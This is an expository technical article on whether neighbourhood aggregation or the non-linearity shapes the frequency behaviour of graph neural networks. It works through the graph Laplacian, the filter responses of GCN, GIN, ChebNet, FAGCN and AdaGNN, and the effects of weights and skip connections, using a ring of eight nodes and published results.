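# Aggregation or non-linearity: what shapes the frequency behaviour of graph neural networks

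## Graph frequencies and the parts of a graph neural network layer

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data on a graph, which is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as papers linked by citations or atoms linked by bonds. Each layer averages every node's features with those of its neighbours, then applies learned weights and a non-linear function. Researchers disagree about which of these operations shapes the output most. Averaging pulls neighbouring values together, so it favours signals that change slowly across the graph, the counterpart of low frequencies in sound. In *Revisiting Graph Neural Networks*, NT and Maehara (2019) concluded that GNNs only perform low-pass filtering, which keeps slow variation and weakens fast variation. Other researchers give the non-linear function a larger role. Gama, Anderson and Sojoudi (2021) study it in *Node-Variant Graph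 Filters in Graph Neural Networks* as a source of frequencies absent from the input.

### Signals, variation and frequency

A graph signal is a list of numbers, one per node. In most datasets, each node has several features, which form a feature matrix X with one row per node and one column per feature. Each column, or channel, is a graph signal.

A graph has no time axis along which a signal could oscillate, so the edges have to supply the notion of fast and slow. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The diagonal matrix D holds the degree of each node, which is its number of neighbours. The normalised graph Laplacian combines the two:

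L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

Here I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a signal x by L subtracts from each node's value a degree-weighted sum of its neighbours' values, so the result is large where a node disagrees with its surroundings. The Dirichlet energy adds up this disagreement over the whole graph:

xᵀLx = Σ (x_u/√d_u − x_v/√d_v)², with one term for each edge (u, v)

A smooth signal, one whose values hardly change across edges, has a small Dirichlet energy for its size. But because the energy formula includes the square roots of the degrees, a signal with zero energy on a connected graph is constant only if all nodes have the same degree. Otherwise, its values grow with the square root of the degree.

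Because L is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1. Each eigenvector u is a signal that L only rescales, so Lu = λu. It follows that uᵀLu = λ, which means the eigenvalue λ is the Dirichlet energy of its own eigenvector. Since λ measures how fast the eigenvector varies across the graph, it is called a graph frequency. All graph frequencies lie between 0 and 2. Fan Chung's textbook chapter *Eigenvalues and the Laplacian of a graph* derives the upper limit by applying the inequality (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) to each edge. A graph reaches this limit only if it has a bipartite connected component, meaning one whose nodes split into two groups with every edge running between the groups.

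The graph Fourier transform rewrites a signal in terms of these eigenvectors. If U is the matrix with the eigenvectors as columns, the transform is x̂ = Uᵀx, and the coefficient x̂_i measures how much of eigenvector i the signal contains. Nothing gets lost, since x = Ux̂ recovers the original and both versions have the same squared length. The share of the squared length at each frequency,

p_i = x̂_i² / Σ_j x̂_j²,

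is the energy distribution of the signal. *Rethinking Graph Neural Networks for Anomaly Detection* (2022) uses this definition to show that anomalous nodes move energy from low frequencies to high ones.

In the new coordinates the Dirichlet energy becomes Σ λ_i x̂_i², a sum in which each frequency counts in proportion to its height. Dividing by the squared length gives the average frequency:

xᵀLx / xᵀx = Σ λ_i p_i

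This ratio is called the Rayleigh quotient. The left-hand side can be computed from the edges and the signal alone, without a full eigendecomposition, which takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of nodes. *GLADMamba* (2025), a method for detecting anomalous graphs, uses the ratio for this reason. For a feature matrix, the ratio is the sum of the Dirichlet energies of all channels divided by the sum of their squared lengths.

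### A ring of eight nodes

For example, eight nodes numbered 0 to 7 can be arranged in a circle, with each joined to the node on either side. Every node then has degree 2, so L subtracts the mean of the two neighbours' values from each node's value.

Now take a wave that completes k cycles on its way around the ring, x_i = cos(2πki/8). A standard identity gives the sum of the two values next to node i:

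cos(2πk(i − 1)/8) + cos(2πk(i + 1)/8) = 2 cos(2πk/8) cos(2πki/8)

The mean of the neighbours is therefore cos(2πk/8) times the node's own value, and L multiplies the whole wave by 1 − cos(2πk/8). The same holds for sines. The proof appears in lecture notes by Rajaraman (2012) for the unnormalised Laplacian D − A, whose eigenvalues on a ring are twice as large. With eight nodes the ring has five distinct frequencies:

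| Cycles around the ring (k) | Graph frequency | Eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | the constant signal |
| 1 | 0.293 | a cosine and a sine |
| 2 | 1 | a cosine and a sine |
| 3 | 1.707 | a cosine and a sine |
| 4 | 2 | the alternating signal |

Three of the frequencies have two eigenvectors each, and the choice of cosine and sine is arbitrary because shifting both waves by the same angle gives an equally valid pair. Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs* that the Laplacian fixes only the space spanned by eigenvectors with the same frequency. The meaningful quantity is therefore the energy at a frequency, summed over all its eigenvectors.

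Two signals on this ring will serve as the standard examples of smooth and rough:

| Node | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cosine | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Alternating signal | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The slow cosine has squared length 4 and Dirichlet energy 1.17, which gives an average frequency of 0.293. The alternating signal has squared length 8 and Dirichlet energy 16, which gives an average frequency of 2, the highest possible on any graph. Their sum has a third of its squared length at frequency 0.293 and two thirds at 2, so its average frequency is about 1.43.

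Halving every value of the alternating signal cuts its Dirichlet energy from 16 to 4 but leaves its average frequency at 2. A drop in Dirichlet energy can therefore mean that a signal has become smoother or merely smaller. The average frequency doesn't depend on the signal's size, but it doesn't show how the energy is spread across frequencies. For example, the signals 1, 0, −1, 0 and 2, 0, 2, 0, each repeated around the ring, both have an average frequency of 1, but the first has all its energy at frequency 1 and the second has half at 0 and half at 2.

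The ring is also a favourable case because "frequency" has its ordinary meaning there. *Graphs as Tools to Improve Deep Learning Methods* (2021) describes a ring as a model of periodic time, with one node per instant. Moving a signal one step around the ring leaves the graph unchanged, and the sampled sines and cosines of classical Fourier analysis are based on this kind of shift. Most graphs have no such shift. *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs* (2012), an early overview, treats rings and similarly regular graphs as exceptions.

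Guo, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, doubt that Laplacian eigenvectors preserve the meaning of Fourier analysis, and Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace the difficulty to the missing shift. Their objection is sound for the analogy with waves, but on any undirected graph an eigenvector with a higher eigenvalue still varies more across the edges, in the degree-weighted sense above. Statements about graph frequency are therefore safe if they concern only variation across edges, but any further meaning carried over from sound or images is doubtful.

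### The three operations in a layer

A typical GNN layer turns a feature matrix X into a new one, X′, by

X′ = σ(SXW)

The matrix S performs the aggregation. It multiplies X from the left, which combines rows, so it mixes each node with its neighbours and treats every channel alike. In the most familiar design, the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling, S is the normalised adjacency matrix of the graph with a self-loop (an edge from a node to itself) added to every node. On the ring, this S replaces each node's value with the mean of its own value and its two neighbours' values.

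The matrix W mixes the channels. It multiplies from the right and combines columns, so it uses no edges. If the slow cosine and the alternating signal are the two columns of X, a suitable W can add them, subtract one from the other or discard either. Training sets the entries of W, while S in a GCN stays fixed.

The function σ is a pointwise non-linearity, meaning that it acts on each entry of the matrix separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Like W, σ does not use the graph's edges.

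Since only S involves the graph, removing it leaves an ordinary neural network that processes each node separately. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (Luan, Hua and colleagues, 2024) pairs GNNs with their counterparts without S. For example, removing both copies of S from a two-layer GCN gives a two-layer perceptron. Comparing the two networks measures how much aggregation helps on a task, but it does not show which frequencies aggregation passes, since a gain in accuracy could come from any of several changes to the spectrum.

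For that, one needs the frequency response. Suppose S is a function of the Laplacian, such as a sum of its powers. Then S acts on each frequency separately, and Gama, Isufi and colleagues (2020), in *Graphs, Convolutions, and Neural Networks*, write its effect as

ŷ_i = h(λ_i) x̂_i

The filter multiplies the coefficient at frequency λ_i by h(λ_i), and the function h is the frequency response. A low-pass filter's response is large at low frequencies and small at high ones. Luan and colleagues note that GNN filters lack the sharp cut-off of an ideal filter in engineering, so "low-pass" here describes a tendency, with no fixed boundary between the frequencies that pass and those that do not.

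Not every aggregation matrix has a frequency response in this sense. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das et al., 2026) describes two complications. First, adding self-loops generally changes the eigenvectors, so the S of a GCN has its own frequencies, which need not match those of L. The eigenvectors do coincide on graphs where all nodes have the same degree, such as the ring. Second, attention models compute the entries of S from the features. The resulting matrix typically mixes the Laplacian's frequencies, in which case a single factor per frequency cannot describe it.

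When S has a frequency response, it multiplies the coefficient of each frequency, so a frequency that is absent from every input channel is still absent after S is applied. Multiplying by W cannot introduce the frequency either, because W only adds up channels that all lack it. In a layer of this kind, only σ can cause frequency creation, the appearance in the output of frequencies that the input did not contain. A linear GNN has no σ, so it cannot create frequencies.

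### Four meanings of "dominate"

The dispute matters in practice because the effect of averaging over neighbours depends on how the labels that a GNN has to predict are arranged on the graph. A graph is homophilic when connected nodes tend to share a label, as in citation networks, where papers often cite others on the same topic. It is heterophilic when connected nodes tend to have different labels, as in some payment networks, where fraudsters transact with ordinary customers. Averaging tends to make the classes easier to tell apart on a homophilic graph, but can make them harder to tell apart on a heterophilic one.

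Labels of +1 and −1 for two classes can be read as a signal on the graph. If all nodes have the same degree, the average frequency of this signal is 2(1 − h), where h is the share of edges that join equal labels. When four consecutive nodes on the ring are labelled +1 and the other four −1, six of the eight edges join equal labels and the average frequency is 0.5. When the labels alternate, no edge joins equal labels and the average frequency is 2. Navuluru and colleagues stress that one graph routinely contains both homophilic and heterophilic neighbourhoods, which a single ratio conceals.

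A network confined to low frequencies would therefore do badly on some tasks. But the claim that aggregation "dominates" a GNN can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The claim may be about the aggregation matrix alone. S and the graph are enough to compute the factor that S applies at each frequency, which takes five numbers on the ring. The result holds before training and for any data. It covers only one of the three operations in a layer and does not show what the other two then do to the spectrum.

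A stronger claim is about which outputs a whole network can learn to produce. One test gives a network the slow cosine as input and the alternating signal as the target. A linear GNN whose S has a frequency response must fail, since the input contains nothing at frequency 2. For a network with ReLU, one has to check whether any weights produce the target and whether training finds them. Success would prove that S does not confine the network to smooth outputs, but not that the network produces rough outputs when the task does not require them.

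A network that can output any frequency may still produce smooth outputs after training if the correct answers are smooth, as they are on a citation graph where most neighbours share a label. Smooth outputs there could result from the aggregation step, the labels or both. To separate the two effects, experiments have to vary one while holding the other fixed, for instance by changing the target while keeping the graph and architecture the same.

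Finally, the claim may be about depth. A factor of 0.9 at some frequency has little effect in one layer, but fifty layers of aggregation alone reduce the component at that frequency to about half a percent of its original size, while a component with a factor of 1 is unchanged. This repeated decay is the usual explanation for oversmoothing, the tendency of node features to become indistinguishable as layers are added. However, the weights and non-linear functions also act fifty times, and they may reinforce or counteract the decay. The conclusion also depends on the measure. If the weights shrink all features towards zero, the Dirichlet energy falls towards zero even when the average frequency stays the same.

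## What neighbourhood aggregation does to each frequency

An aggregation matrix S that is a sum of powers of the Laplacian acts on each frequency separately. To see why, write it as

S = g(L) = c₀I + c₁L + c₂L² + …

For an eigenvector u, multiplying Lu = λu by L gives L²u = λ²u, then L³u = λ³u, and so on. Adding up these terms with their coefficients gives

Su = (c₀ + c₁λ + c₂λ² + …)u = g(λ)u

The result is the same eigenvector, multiplied by the number g(λ). Since every signal is a sum of eigenvectors, x = Σ x̂_i u_i, it follows that

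Sx = Σ g(λ_i) x̂_i u_i

A coefficient of zero stays zero whatever g is, so a linear graph filter cannot create a missing frequency. Applying the filter K times multiplies the coefficient by g(λ_i)^K, which also leaves zero at zero. On the ring, for example, filtering can only enlarge, shrink or invert a slow cosine.

A filter also removes a frequency permanently, but only if g is exactly zero at that frequency. Any other factor, however small, leaves the component in the signal, and later weights can scale it up again. A weakened component is lost only when something else, such as noise, masks what remains of it.

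### The response of one step and of several

The simplest aggregation matrix, D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), has no self-loops. It equals I − L, so its frequency response is 1 − λ, and K steps have the response (1 − λ)^K.

Self-loops change the response. On a d-regular graph, where every node has d neighbours, L = I − A/d and therefore A = d(I − L). Self-loops raise every degree to d + 1, so the GCN's matrix is

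S = (A + I)/(d + 1) = I − (d/(d + 1))L

One step multiplies frequency λ by 1 − λd/(d + 1), and K steps multiply it by (1 − λd/(d + 1))^K. On the ring, d is 2 and the factors are as follows:

| Graph frequency | 0 | 0.293 | 1 | 1.707 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no self-loops | 1 | 0.707 | 0 | −0.707 | −1 |
| Two steps, no self-loops | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One step, self-loops | 1 | 0.805 | 0.333 | −0.138 | −0.333 |
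| Two steps, self-loops | 1 | 0.648 | 0.111 | 0.019 | 0.111 |

Without self-loops, averaging flips the sign of the alternating signal but keeps its full size, because both neighbours of every node have the opposite value. The filter removes the middle of the spectrum and keeps both ends, so NT and Maehara compare it to a band-stop filter. It can also make a signal rougher. One step without self-loops raises the average frequency of the slow cosine plus the alternating signal from 1.43 to 1.66. With self-loops, one step lowers it to 0.73 and a second step to 0.39.

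Even with self-loops, the filter isn't strictly low-pass, because its response falls to zero at frequency 1.5 and then grows again in magnitude. After two steps, the alternating signal, which is the roughest on the ring, keeps 11% of its amplitude, while the slightly smoother component at 1.707 keeps 2%.

The size of this rise depends on the degree. On a d-regular graph the response is zero at (d + 1)/d, and at frequency 2 it is −(d − 1)/(d + 1), which is −0.33 for degree 2, −0.6 for degree 4 and −0.82 for degree 10. As the degree grows, the self-loop has less weight and the filter approaches 1 − λ. But the graph's frequencies also change with its degree. If every node is a neighbour of every other, all frequencies except 0 equal (d + 1)/d, where the response is zero, so a single step turns any signal into its mean.

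Adding more self-loops flattens the response curve. With γ self-loops per node, the response is 1 − λd/(d + γ). If γ equals d, this becomes 1 − λ/2, which falls steadily from 1 to 0. If γ is very large, the response is close to 1 at every frequency and the filter does almost nothing. Parallel edges, which *Learning from Heterophilic Graphs* (2025) considers alongside self-loops, have the opposite effect, because doubling every edge of a regular graph doubles d in the formula.

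Kipf and Welling's first version of the GCN had a response that fell steadily as frequency rose. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* that it used the matrix I + D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), whose response at frequency λ over K steps is (2 − λ)^K. Six steps multiply the lowest frequency by 64, and Kipf and Welling switched to the matrix with self-loops to avoid such numerical problems. The new matrix keeps the factor at frequency 0 equal to 1, but its response rises again at high frequencies.

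### Graphs with unequal degrees

On an irregular graph, where self-loops change the eigenvectors, the GCN's matrix is a function of L̃ = I − S, the Laplacian of the graph with self-loops. Its response is exactly 1 − λ̃, where λ̃ is an eigenvalue of L̃. The proof above holds for these frequencies but not for those of L.

Even a purely linear GCN step can introduce a frequency of L that the input lacked. For example, the nodes of a three-node path have degrees 1, 2 and 1, so the signal (1, √2, 1) has all its energy at frequency 0 of L. One linear GCN step turns it into about (1.08, 1.29, 1.08), which has 0.7% of its energy at frequency 2.

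*Analyzing the Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks in a Spectral Perspective* (Balcilar, Renton and colleagues, 2021) measures this effect on real graphs by computing the matrix UᵀSU, where U holds the eigenvectors of L. Its diagonal entries are the factors that S applies to each frequency, and its off-diagonal entries are the amounts that S transfers from one frequency to another. The off-diagonal entries are zero on a ring of 1,001 nodes, but some are nonzero on the citation networks Cora and Citeseer. The diagonal still roughly follows the formula for regular graphs, with the average degree in place of d. For Citeseer, whose average degree is 2.77, the formula puts the zero of the response at 1.36, and the measured value is about 1.35.

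### What shrinking eigenvalues prove

The usual argument that GCNs are low-pass filters relies on a theorem that adding self-loops lowers the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian. Wu and colleagues proved this for the largest eigenvalue, which falls from 2 to about 1.5 on Cora. NT and Maehara proved that every eigenvalue above zero falls, and keeps falling as the number of self-loops grows.

Jiang and colleagues agree that GCNs favour low frequencies, but object that this theorem doesn't show it. The theorem concerns the Laplacian's eigenvalues, whereas "low-pass" describes how the aggregation matrix scales each frequency component.

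The eigenvalue result is not sufficient on its own. Aggregating with L̃ itself, whose response is λ̃, gives a high-pass filter, yet self-loops shrink its eigenvalues in the same way.

But Wu and colleagues also state the response, (1 − λ̃)^K, and the two facts together show that the lowest frequency gets the largest factor. The magnitude of 1 − λ̃ is 1 at frequency 0 and reaches 1 again only at frequency 2. Self-loops push the largest eigenvalue below 2, so every component above frequency 0 shrinks at each step. On the ring, self-loops change the factor for the alternating signal from −1 to −0.333. The proof therefore depends on this reduction in the largest eigenvalue for any graph with a bipartite component.

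The argument doesn't show that the response falls steadily. Wu and colleagues overstate the result slightly when they write that the smaller spectrum eliminates the effect of negative coefficients, because the factor is still −0.5 at Cora's largest eigenvalue of about 1.5.

Jiang and colleagues derive the low-pass behaviour differently. They treat the number of aggregation steps as time and compare (I + S)X, the sum of the features before and after a step, with the classical low-pass filter that adds each sample to the previous one. However, with S = I − L, applying I + S to an eigenvector of L multiplies it by 2 − λ, the response of Kipf and Welling's first version. Both derivations lead to the same factor, so their conclusion that low-pass behaviour cannot be deduced from the Laplacian is wrong for this filter. They also doubt whether Laplacian eigenvectors should be called "frequencies",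 but this doesn't affect the algebra.

### The case for low-pass filtering as an explanation

A low-pass filter helps only if the useful part of the data is smooth. NT and Maehara's central assumption is that the observed features are the sum of true features and white noise. The true features contain only low frequencies and suffice for the task, while the noise has the same expected energy at every frequency. Under this assumption, aggregation removes more noise than signal.

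On the ring, averaging three independent noise values leaves a third of the noise energy, while the slow cosine keeps 65% of its energy. One GCN step therefore nearly doubles the signal-to-noise ratio. After two steps, the noise keeps 23% of its energy and the cosine 42%, so the ratio is slightly lower than after one. NT and Maehara prove more generally that additional steps distort the true features more but leave less noise. The remaining noise falls in line with the probability that a random walk returns to its starting node after twice as many steps.

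They also derive the filter from a denoising problem, which is to find the signal that minimises the squared distance to the observed features plus the Dirichlet energy. The solution multiplies the component at each frequency λ by 1/(1 + λ), and plain aggregation uses the first-order approximation near zero, 1 − λ. At λ = 2 the exact factor is 0.33 and the approximation gives −1, so the derivation justifies plain aggregation only for low frequencies.

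To test the assumption, NT and Maehara rebuilt the features of the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed from only the lowest k frequencies. They then trained a two-layer perceptron, which does not use the edges, on the rebuilt features. Accuracy tended to peak when the perceptron received no more than the lowest fifth of the spectrum. On Cora, adding high frequencies only reduced accuracy. Adding artificial noise to the features changed the results at low frequencies relatively little.

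This is good evidence that the useful information in these three datasets is mostly smooth. But it comes from a perceptron, so it doesn't show what a GNN does with the data.

Two theorems connect the assumption to networks. The first is about gfNN, NT and Maehara's name for a model that aggregates the raw features a few times and then passes them to a perceptron. If the true features contain no frequency above a small value ε, gfNN's output differs from the same perceptron's output on the true features by an amount that shrinks roughly with √ε. The second theorem gives a weaker bound, which shrinks with the fourth root of ε, for a two-layer GCN with a ReLU between its aggregation steps. Its proof uses the fact that ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so a smooth signal stays mostly smooth.

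Both bounds also grow with the size of the weight matrices, so large weights can make them uninformative. More importantly, they assume that the true features are smooth, so they don't cover tasks that depend on high frequencies. They also don't show that a GCN can't produce a rough output.

In the experiments, gfNN, which filters once at the start, was about as accurate as the GCN, which filters in every layer. gfNN reached 80.9% on Cora, 69.3% on Citeseer and 81.2% on Pubmed, and the GCN reached 80.0%, 69.6% and 79.3%.

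Results differed on an artificial dataset, for which NT and Maehara placed two classes of points on two concentric circles and linked each point to its five nearest neighbours. SGC, Wu and colleagues' GCN without the non-linear functions, reached 54.5% accuracy, close to chance, while the GCN reached 83.9% and gfNN 84.6%. Averaging over neighbours does not make the circles linearly separable, so a classifier needs a non-linear function to tell them apart.

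NT and Maehara conclude that a GCN layer is best understood as a denoising step, and that GNNs suit problems where their assumption holds. The evidence supports this for citation networks, but not the broader claim in their abstract that GNNs only perform low-pass filtering, since their GCN solved a problem that the filter with a linear classifier could not.

### Other aggregation matrices

Balcilar and colleagues compared the GCN's filter with those of three other architectures. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) sums the neighbours' values instead of averaging them and gives the node's own value a weight of 1 + ε, where ε is learned. The graph attention network (GAT) computes each neighbour's weight from the features. ChebNet applies several fixed polynomials of the Laplacian and learns separate channel weights for each.

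| Architecture | Response on a d-regular graph | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1 − λd/(d + 1) | a fixed line, zero at (d + 1)/d |
| GIN | d + 1 + ε − dλ | a line whose zero moves with ε |
| GAT | no general formula | similar to GCN on average |
| ChebNet | a weighted sum of 1, λ − 1, 2λ² − 4λ + 1 and higher polynomials (if the largest frequency is 2) | a curve set by the weights |

With ε = 0, GIN on the ring has three times the response of the GCN. With ε = −2, its factors are 1, 0.41, −1, −2.41 and −3, so it amplifies the highest frequencies most. A straight-line response can't single out a band in the middle of the spectrum, but ChebNet can with enough polynomials. Jiang and colleagues point out that a polynomial can match any desired response exactly if its degree is one less than the number of distinct frequencies. On the ring this takes five polynomials, including the constant, but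 Balcilar and colleagues note that most experiments use two or three.

GAT's frequency response had to be estimated. The estimates came from 240 random sets of attention weights on Cora and from a network with 50 attention heads trained on two collections of protein graphs. The responses varied around a curve much like the GCN's.

They then tested whether whole networks could learn a given filter. The input was an image of 100 × 100 pixels, with each pixel linked to its four neighbours, and the target was the same image after low-pass, band-pass or high-pass filtering. All networks had three graph layers and about 30,000 parameters. The sums of squared errors were:

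| Target | GCN | GIN | GAT | ChebNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass | 15.55 | 11.01 | 10.50 | 3.44 |
| Band-pass | 79.72 | 63.24 | 79.68 | 17.30 |
| High-pass | 29.51 | 14.27 | 29.10 | 2.04 |

The results fit the frequency responses. GIN halves the GCN's error on the high-pass target, where its adjustable linear response should help, and only ChebNet does well on the band-pass target. Since these networks also contain learned weights and non-linear functions, the results suggest that the aggregation matrix limits what a whole network learns in practice. But they come from one image on one grid, and training may have missed weights that produce the target.

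Another experiment by Balcilar and colleagues fits less well. They divided images of handwritten digits into about 75 regions each, linked neighbouring regions and trained the networks to recognise the digit. With only the brightness of each region as input, ChebNet reached 91.1% accuracy, GIN 65.0%, GAT 62.6% and the GCN 11.4%, which is near chance. They attribute ChebNet's lead to its wider range of filters. But GAT and the GCN have similar average responses, and GAT still beat the GCN by 51 percentage points, so at least this gap must have another cause. GAT's weights differ from edge to edge, which an average response does not capture.

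### Adjustable filters

If a fixed low-pass filter limits GNNs, the natural remedy is to learn the filter during training. Bo, Wang and colleagues (2021) began *Beyond Low-frequency Information in Graph Convolutional Networks* with a test on artificial graphs of 200 nodes in two classes. They kept the probability of an edge within a class at 0.05 and raised the probability of an edge between classes from 0.01 to 0.1. As the graphs became more heterophilic, classification got worse with low-pass features and better with high-pass features.

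The model FAGCN combines two filters with the responses c + 1 − λ and c − 1 + λ, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. One filter's response at frequency λ equals the other's at 2 − λ. The low-pass filter adds the neighbours' values to a node's own value, and the high-pass filter subtracts them. FAGCN mixes the two filters separately for every edge, which leaves a single coefficient a between −1 and 1 for each neighbour. The network computes this coefficient from the features of the two nodes.

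If a were the same on every edge, FAGCN's frequency response would be c + a(1 − λ), which is low-pass for positive a and high-pass for negative a. But a varies between edges, so FAGCN, like other attention models, generally has no single frequency response.

The learned coefficients mostly matched expectations. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed they were all positive. On Chameleon and Squirrel, two heterophilic networks of Wikipedia pages, many edges between nodes of different classes had negative coefficients. On a network of actors the coefficients were close to zero, so neighbours had little effect on the model's output.

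Dong, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *AdaGNN*, adjust the filter by channel instead of by edge. Each layer computes x − φL̃x, where φ is a learned number for each channel, and K layers have the response

(1 − φ₁λ̃)(1 − φ₂λ̃) … (1 − φ_Kλ̃)

When every φ is 1, this is the GCN's filter, and with negative values it amplifies high frequencies. Each layer can have one zero at any frequency above 0, but its factor at frequency 0 is always 1, so AdaGNN can suppress the smoothest component only relative to the others, by amplifying them. The formula leaves out the first layer's weight matrix and ReLU. Later layers have neither, so the response is exact for the hidden channels that leave the first layer, but not for the original features.

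With two layers, AdaGNN reached 88.5% accuracy on the social network BlogCatalog, against 74.0% for the GCN. On Cora, AdaGNN reached 81.6% and the GCN 81.3%. The GCN's fixed low-pass filter is evidently good enough for Cora but much less so for BlogCatalog.

Both models are based on the assumption that a GCN's failures come from its frequency response, and in particular that heterophilic labels require a high-pass filter. Bo and colleagues found a counterexample in their own data. With Chameleon's labels from earlier work, the GCN reached 59.8% and a perceptron that ignores edges only 46.4%, so low-pass aggregation helped on a heterophilic graph. They found this strange and divided the pages into new classes by traffic. With the new labels, the perceptron beat the GCN by 74.3% to 72.3%. FAGCN did best with both sets of labels, but only the results with the new labels fit their explanation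 for its success.

More recent work suggests the first result was not an accident. In *Exact Generalisation Error Exposes Benchmarks Skew Graph Neural Networks Success (or Failure)*, Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026) added edges between nodes of different classes to Squirrel, and the GCN's accuracy rose. When they did the same to Cora, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the graph became extremely heterophilic.

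The ring suggests how this can happen. Suppose the labels alternate and the features are the labels plus a little noise. One GCN step multiplies the label signal by −0.333, leaving a ninth of the signal's energy and a third of the noise's. The signal-to-noise ratio falls to a third of its original value, but if the noise was weak, the classes remain easy to separate. The classifier only has to reverse the sign and scale the result up.

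Ayday and colleagues also derived an exact formula for the expected error of linear GNNs, assuming that the features and the target share the Laplacian's eigenvectors. The error is smallest when the filtered features have the same energy at each frequency as the target. The best filter response therefore depends on the features as well as the labels, so homophily alone cannot determine it.

They illustrated this with two separate copies of Cora, one for each class. No edge joins different classes, so the label signal is as smooth as possible and a low-pass filter should be ideal. The GCN did no better than guessing when both copies had identical features, but it did well with random features. An adjustable filter would also have failed on the identical features, because the component that distinguishes the copies is absent from the input and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero.

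## How learned weights and skip connections change the filter

A layer can produce a rough output even when its aggregation matrix S is a low-pass filter. The weight matrix W can cause this, and so can a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Both are linear, so a rough output from a trained network is not evidence that ReLU created high frequencies.

### Cancelling a frequency by mixing channels

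Suppose each node on the ring has two features. The first channel is the slow cosine plus the alternating signal, and the second is the slow cosine minus the alternating signal. One GCN step multiplies the cosine ("low" in the table) by 0.805 and the alternating signal ("high") by −0.333:

| Channel | Before aggregation | After aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| First | low + high | 0.805 low − 0.333 high |
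| Second | low − high | 0.805 low + 0.333 high |
| First minus second | 2 high | −0.667 high |

A weight matrix with the single column (1, −1) subtracts the second channel from the first. This cancels the slow cosine and leaves only the alternating signal, at strength 0.667 and with its sign reversed. Aggregation lowers each channel's average frequency from 1.43 to 0.73, and the subtraction then raises it to 2.

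Wang and Zhang (2022) describe the general rule in *How Powerful are Spectral Graph Neural Networks*. Let x̂_λ be the row of coefficients at frequency λ, with one entry per channel. Aggregation and mixing turn it into g(λ)x̂_λW, so W combines channels within each frequency but moves nothing between frequencies. W removes a frequency from an output channel if that channel's column of W is perpendicular to x̂_λ. In the example, the row is (1, 1) for the slow cosine and (1, −1) for the alternating signal, so the column (1, −1) removes only the cosine.

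This works only if the features contain the wanted frequency and S has not multiplied it by zero. The channels must also contain the frequencies in different proportions. If both channels were multiples of low + high, every combination of them would be too. With a single channel, W is a number, so it cannot change the shape of the spectrum.

Real features usually meet the first condition. Wang and Zhang checked ten benchmark datasets, including Cora and Squirrel, and found no missing frequency in any of them. However, they count a frequency as present if its coefficient is not zero, so some frequencies may be too faint to separate from noise.

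The number of channels also limits exact cancellation. With d channels, a column of W has d entries and can typically cancel at most d − 1 components while keeping the rest. Cora has 2,708 nodes and therefore 2,708 components. A hidden layer with 64 channels could cancel 63 of them. Weights can weaken many more components without cancelling them exactly, but how well this works depends on the features.

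### Skip connections with a negative weight

Subtracting the aggregated features from the original ones gives X − SX, whose response is 1 − g(λ). On the ring, g(λ) = 1 − 2λ/3, so the response is 2λ/3, a high-pass filter:

| Graph frequency | 0 | 0.293 | 1 | 1.707 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SX | 1 | 0.805 | 0.333 | −0.138 | −0.333 |
| X + SX | 2 | 1.805 | 1.333 | 0.862 | 0.667 |
| X − SX | 0 | 0.195 | 0.667 | 1.138 | 1.333 |

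The subtraction removes the constant signal and enlarges the alternating signal by a third. It raises the average frequency of the single channel low + high from 1.43 to 1.98. Unlike cancellation between channels, it needs only one channel and has the same response for all features.

Jiang and colleagues compare this operation to the classical high-pass filter that subtracts the previous sample from each sample. The 2022 survey *Graph Neural Networks for Graphs with Heterophily* calls ε + 1 − λ a low-pass response and ε − 1 + λ a high-pass one, the same pair as in FAGCN. However, the magnitude of the first falls steadily with λ, and that of the second rises steadily, only if ε is at least 1.

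A skip connection with a positive weight can slow smoothing, but only a negative weight can reverse it. With a positive weight, X + SX still favours low frequencies, although less abruptly than SX in the middle of the spectrum. This fits Ayday and colleagues' finding that skip connections reduce the loss of high frequencies in deeper GCNs.

### Positive and negative eigenvalues

In a trained network the layer is X + SXW, and training determines the signs in W. Di Giovanni, Rowbottom and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding convolution on graphs via energies*, worked out the effect for symmetric W. If w is an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue μ, then

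(X + SXW)w = Xw + μSXw = (I + μS)Xw

Here Xw is a graph signal made by mixing the channels in fixed proportions, and the layer filters it with the response 1 + μg(λ). A symmetric W with d rows has d perpendicular eigenvectors, so the layer acts as d separate filters, one for each mixture.

Di Giovanni and colleagues use S without self-loops and multiply the update by a step size τ. After m layers with the same W, the factor at frequency λ is

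(1 + τμ(1 − λ))^m

For small steps, a positive μ amplifies signal components with frequencies below 1 and shrinks those with frequencies above 1, while a negative μ does the opposite. On the ring, with τ = 1 and μ = −0.5, each layer multiplies the constant signal by 0.5 and the alternating signal by 1.5. After ten layers, the alternating signal has grown by a factor of about 59,000 relative to the constant signal.

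Di Giovanni and colleagues also explain this behaviour through an energy that generalises the Dirichlet energy. The continuous-time version of the linear update follows the steepest descent of this energy if and only if the weights are symmetric. Descent shrinks differences across edges along eigenvectors of W with positive eigenvalues, where those differences add to the energy, and enlarges them along eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, where they reduce it. They call these effects attraction and repulsion, respectively.

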